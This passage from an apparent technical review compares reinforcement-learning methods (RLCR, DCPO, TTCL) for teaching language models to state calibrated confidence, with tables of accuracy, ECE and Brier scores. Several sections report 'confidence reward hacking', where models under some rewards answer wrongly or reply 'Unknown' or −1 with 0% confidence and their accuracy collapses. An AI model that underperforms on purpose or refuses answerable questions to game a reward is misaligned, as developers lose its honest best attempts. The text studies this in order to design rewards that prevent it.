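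| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | Score for always stating the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.239 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.233 |
| Correctness reward, with a separate classifier for confidence | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.233 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.235 |

RLCR reduced the expected calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The model trained only for correctness got 37% of its answers wrong, so its calibration error of 0.37 is about what it would have scored by claiming 100% confidence every time.

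The gain in skill is much smaller than the gain in calibration. A model with RLCR's accuracy could score 0.235 by stating 62.1% confidence in every answer, so RLCR's score of 0.21 amounts to a skill of only about 0.11. Roughly five sixths of the improvement from 0.37 to 0.21 requires no information about individual answers.

The other two models that Damani and colleagues trained did not show even this small gain. With RLCR, OLMo-2-7B had a Brier score of 0.24, about the same as a constant forecast of its base rate would get. Qwen3-8B scored 0.28, worse than the 0.236 for a constant forecast of its base rate, and its ECE was still 0.23. Both were much better calibrated than versions trained only for correctness.

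Calibration also carried over only partly to new kinds of questions. On six other datasets, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense, the Qwen2.5 model had an average ECE of 0.21 after RLCR, compared with 0.46 after training for correctness and 0.40 before either kind of training. Its average Brier score after RLCR was also 0.21. Its accuracy averaged 56.2%, so the average base-rate score would be 0.246 if accuracy was the same on all six datasets, and lower if it varied. These averages therefore don't show whether the model had any skill.

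The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the correctness-trained model to write an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

A higher skill score from another experiment shows the effect of mixing easy and hard questions. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, used the RLCR reward to train the smaller Qwen2.5-3B on BigMath, a collection of mathematics problems. They sorted the problems by how often another model, Llama 3.1 8B, could solve them. Their results make it possible to calculate skill for each group:

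| Problems | Accuracy | Brier score | Base-rate score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95.3% | 0.052 | 0.045 | −0.15 |
| Medium | 74.8% | 0.166 | 0.188 | 0.12 |
| Hard | 31.2% | 0.236 | 0.215 | −0.10 |
| All | 66.8% | 0.153 | 0.222 | 0.31 |

The pooled skill of 0.31 comes almost entirely from telling easy problems from hard ones, as with the forecasts for two islands. Within the groups, confidence tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, with AUROCs of about 0.7. But the model was underconfident by 9 percentage points on easy problems and overconfident by 19 on hard ones, which canceled the benefit of this difference.

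### Conditions for a reward that a model cannot hack

Tan and colleagues use the term "confidence reward hacking" for a model that answers wrongly, or declines to answer, because a well-calibrated failure earns more than an honest attempt. They work out which rewards rule this out. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. The expected reward is

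pf(c) + (1 − p)g(c)

For honesty to be the best policy, the slope of this expression must be zero at c = p. Writing f′ and g′ for the slopes of the two rewards, that means

pf′(p) + (1 − p)g′(p) = 0

Tan and colleagues show that if a reward always makes it best for a model to report its confidence honestly, then as the reported confidence increases, the reward for a correct answer, f, never falls and the reward for a wrong answer, g, never rises.

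The remaining condition concerns effort. An honest model earns pf(p) + (1 − p)g(p). The slope of this amount is

f(p) − g(p) + pf′(p) + (1 − p)g′(p) = f(p) − g(p)

because the last two terms add up to zero. A better chance of being right therefore pays as long as right answers earn more than wrong ones at the same confidence. The gap between f and g is smallest at 0% confidence, so a developer has to check only that point. A right answer with 0% confidence must earn at least as much as a wrong answer with 0% confidence.

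With a Brier penalty of weight k, a right answer stated with 0% confidence receives a reward of 1 − k and a wrong one receives 0, so k can be at most 1 if the right answer is not to receive less. With the log score, the same right answer receives minus infinity. Rewarding correctness alone passes the test only weakly, because the reward doesn't depend on the stated confidence.

### Accuracy by difficulty

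Tan and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B with rewards that pass the test and rewards that fail it. One of their four datasets was a modified version of HotpotQA, similar to the one Damani and colleagues used. Easy questions came with both key paragraphs, medium ones with one, and hard ones with neither.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
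| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Brier penalty doubled | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness plus log score with a weight of 0.19 | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |
| Brier or log score alone | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% |

Under the doubled penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, as expected if it declined to answer mainly when it was unlikely to be right. It lost more right answers under the log score, which fits that score's higher break-even point of 65%.

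The log score with a weight of 0.19 did no harm because the model could state only 101 confidence values, the lowest of which counted as about 0.5%. At that weight, an honest answer loses its advantage only when its chance of being right is below about 0.5%. Limiting the range of confidence a model can state can therefore prevent the log score from doing harm.

By the end of training with a hackable reward, the 3B model sometimes replied "Unknown" with 0% confidence. Some users would prefer that to a guess when a question's key paragraphs are missing, and Tan and colleagues describe how to design rewards that make a model abstain when its confidence is low. But a developer who wants the model's best attempt may get refusals without having chosen a confidence threshold for them. The problem is easy to miss because average accuracy can rise during training while the model stops answering the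 hardest questions.

Passing the test doesn't guarantee good results either. Tan and colleagues also tried a reward of c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, which meets all the conditions. On DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems, accuracy on the easiest third was 33% with this reward, compared with 53% when only correctness was rewarded. The conditions determine which policy earns the most reward, but training may not find that policy.

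### Why the log score failed in one study and not the other

Damani and colleagues had also expected the log score to cause trouble, and it did in an artificial task. The model saw up to five draws from a set of five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. The prompt also let it answer −1 with 0% confidence if it was very unsure. When the reward was correctness plus the log score, the model soon answered −1 nearly every time and its accuracy fell to 0%. With RLCR, it made real predictions, got 34.4% of them right, and had an ECE of 0.02.

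On HotpotQA, however, they found no sign of hacking. The model trained with the log score had an ECE of 0.07 and answered 59.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 62.1% for RLCR. On the same kind of question, with both key paragraphs present, the model that Tan and colleagues trained answered only 20.2% correctly.

The log score's effect on accuracy depends on the questions. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, it barely changed accuracy on the original HotpotQA (64.7%, compared with 65.7% for the correctness reward alone). It lowered accuracy on hard BigMath problems from 32% to 27%, and on DeepMath-103K it reduced accuracy to almost zero. With the correctness reward, the 3B model answered about two thirds of the questions correctly on the two datasets where the log score did little harm, and about 42% on the two where it did a lot of harm. That is consistent with a break-even point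 of 65%. But Damani and colleagues also trained on questions with missing paragraphs, so the type of question can't explain why their model kept answering.

Damani and colleagues suggest that model size plays a part. Their model had 7 billion parameters, while the one Tan and colleagues used had 3 billion. The prompts also differed. Tan and colleagues told their model that its aim was to maximize its score, and that higher confidence would raise the score for a right answer and lower it for a wrong one. The HotpotQA prompt from Damani and colleagues asked for an analysis and a confidence level without mentioning a score.

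Whether the model happens to find the exploit may also matter, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only responses that the model tries. The prompt revealed the exploit in the artificial task. On HotpotQA the model would have had to find it, and small steps toward it don't always increase the reward. With the log score, the expected reward for an honest answer is lowest at a 27% chance of being right. If a model with a 50% chance gets slightly worse, its expected reward therefore falls. Getting worse increases the reward only if the model ends up wrong almost every time.

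Neither team varied model size, prompt and training method one at a time, so the cause remains uncertain. Developers still have reason to prefer RLCR to the log score, because it was slightly more accurate and better calibrated on HotpotQA and doesn't give the model an incentive to fail.

### Training the answer and the confidence separately

Ma and colleagues argue that even a reward like RLCR's makes training harder. A model is usually more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, so a training step that makes right answers more common also raises its average confidence. If the model is already overconfident, reducing its calibration error requires lowering that confidence. They prove that improving accuracy and reducing calibration error conflict under these conditions.

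This doesn't contradict the proof for RLCR, which concerns the best final policy and not the steps toward it. The conflict may also be weaker than the result suggests, because the derivation treats accuracy as fixed when reducing the calibration error, but higher accuracy also reduces that error when a model is overconfident.

Their method, DCPO, divides each response into two parts. The correctness reward adjusts only the reasoning and the answer, and a calibration reward adjusts only the stated confidence. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems and averaged the results over five test sets:

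| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without the separation | 57.3% | 0.258 |

DCPO kept more accuracy than RLCR and had a slightly lower ECE. Ma and colleagues say that RLCR lowers accuracy by several points, based on a comparison with the correctness-trained model, which scored 60.4% when they took its confidence from token probabilities. When that model also had to state its confidence, it scored 57.4%, only about one point above RLCR. It is therefore unclear how much accuracy RLCR loses in this comparison, and the other two teams found almost no loss.

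Tan and colleagues point out that the calibration reward in DCPO is not a proper score. It is the negative of the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target, which is a weighted average of the result for that answer (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of right answers among eight attempts. Suppose 70% of the attempts are right, the model can't tell which, and the two parts of the target have equal weight. The target is then 85% for right answers and 35% for wrong ones, and the model minimizes its average distance from the target by stating 85%. The good ECE shows that this incentive did little damage here, but using the Brier score with the share of right answers as the target would remove it.

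Separation also removes the reward for deliberately wrong answers, because a low Brier penalty no longer makes a wrong answer more likely. The clearest evidence comes from Damani and colleagues. Accuracy fell to 0% when the Brier reward applied to the whole response, but was 62.0% when it applied only to the analysis and the confidence.

But the confidence estimates in that experiment were poor. Their Brier score was 0.24, no better than always predicting the base rate, and their AUROC was 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. Damani and colleagues suspect that a model already trained for correctness is a bad starting point, and that learning to answer and to estimate confidence together helps. DCPO trains both together, which may be why separation worked better for Ma and colleagues.

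*TTCL* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same separation to adapt a model to new questions without an answer key. After RLCR training on mathematics, Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 0.730 on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. In the *TTCL* method, the model answers each new question several times. The method treats the most common answer as correct and uses the share of replies that agree with each answer as the target for a Brier reward. Training this way on Natural Questions reduced the ECE to 0.290.

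The method could reinforce its own mistakes. As the replies become more alike, the confidence targets rise, until every reply might give the same wrong answer with nearly 100% confidence. To slow this down, Zhang and colleagues take the targets from earlier rounds of training and update them gradually. They also prove that the calibration objective differs from the ideal one by at most twice the average gap between agreement among replies and the true chance of being right, so the guarantee is useful only when agreement is a good guide to correctness.

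A model can remain poorly calibrated after this training. Training the ordinary Qwen3-8B with the method reduced its ECE on SimpleQA from 0.906 to 0.352, while accuracy rose from 2.2% to 3.5%. At that final accuracy, stating 0% confidence for every answer would have given an ECE of 0.035.
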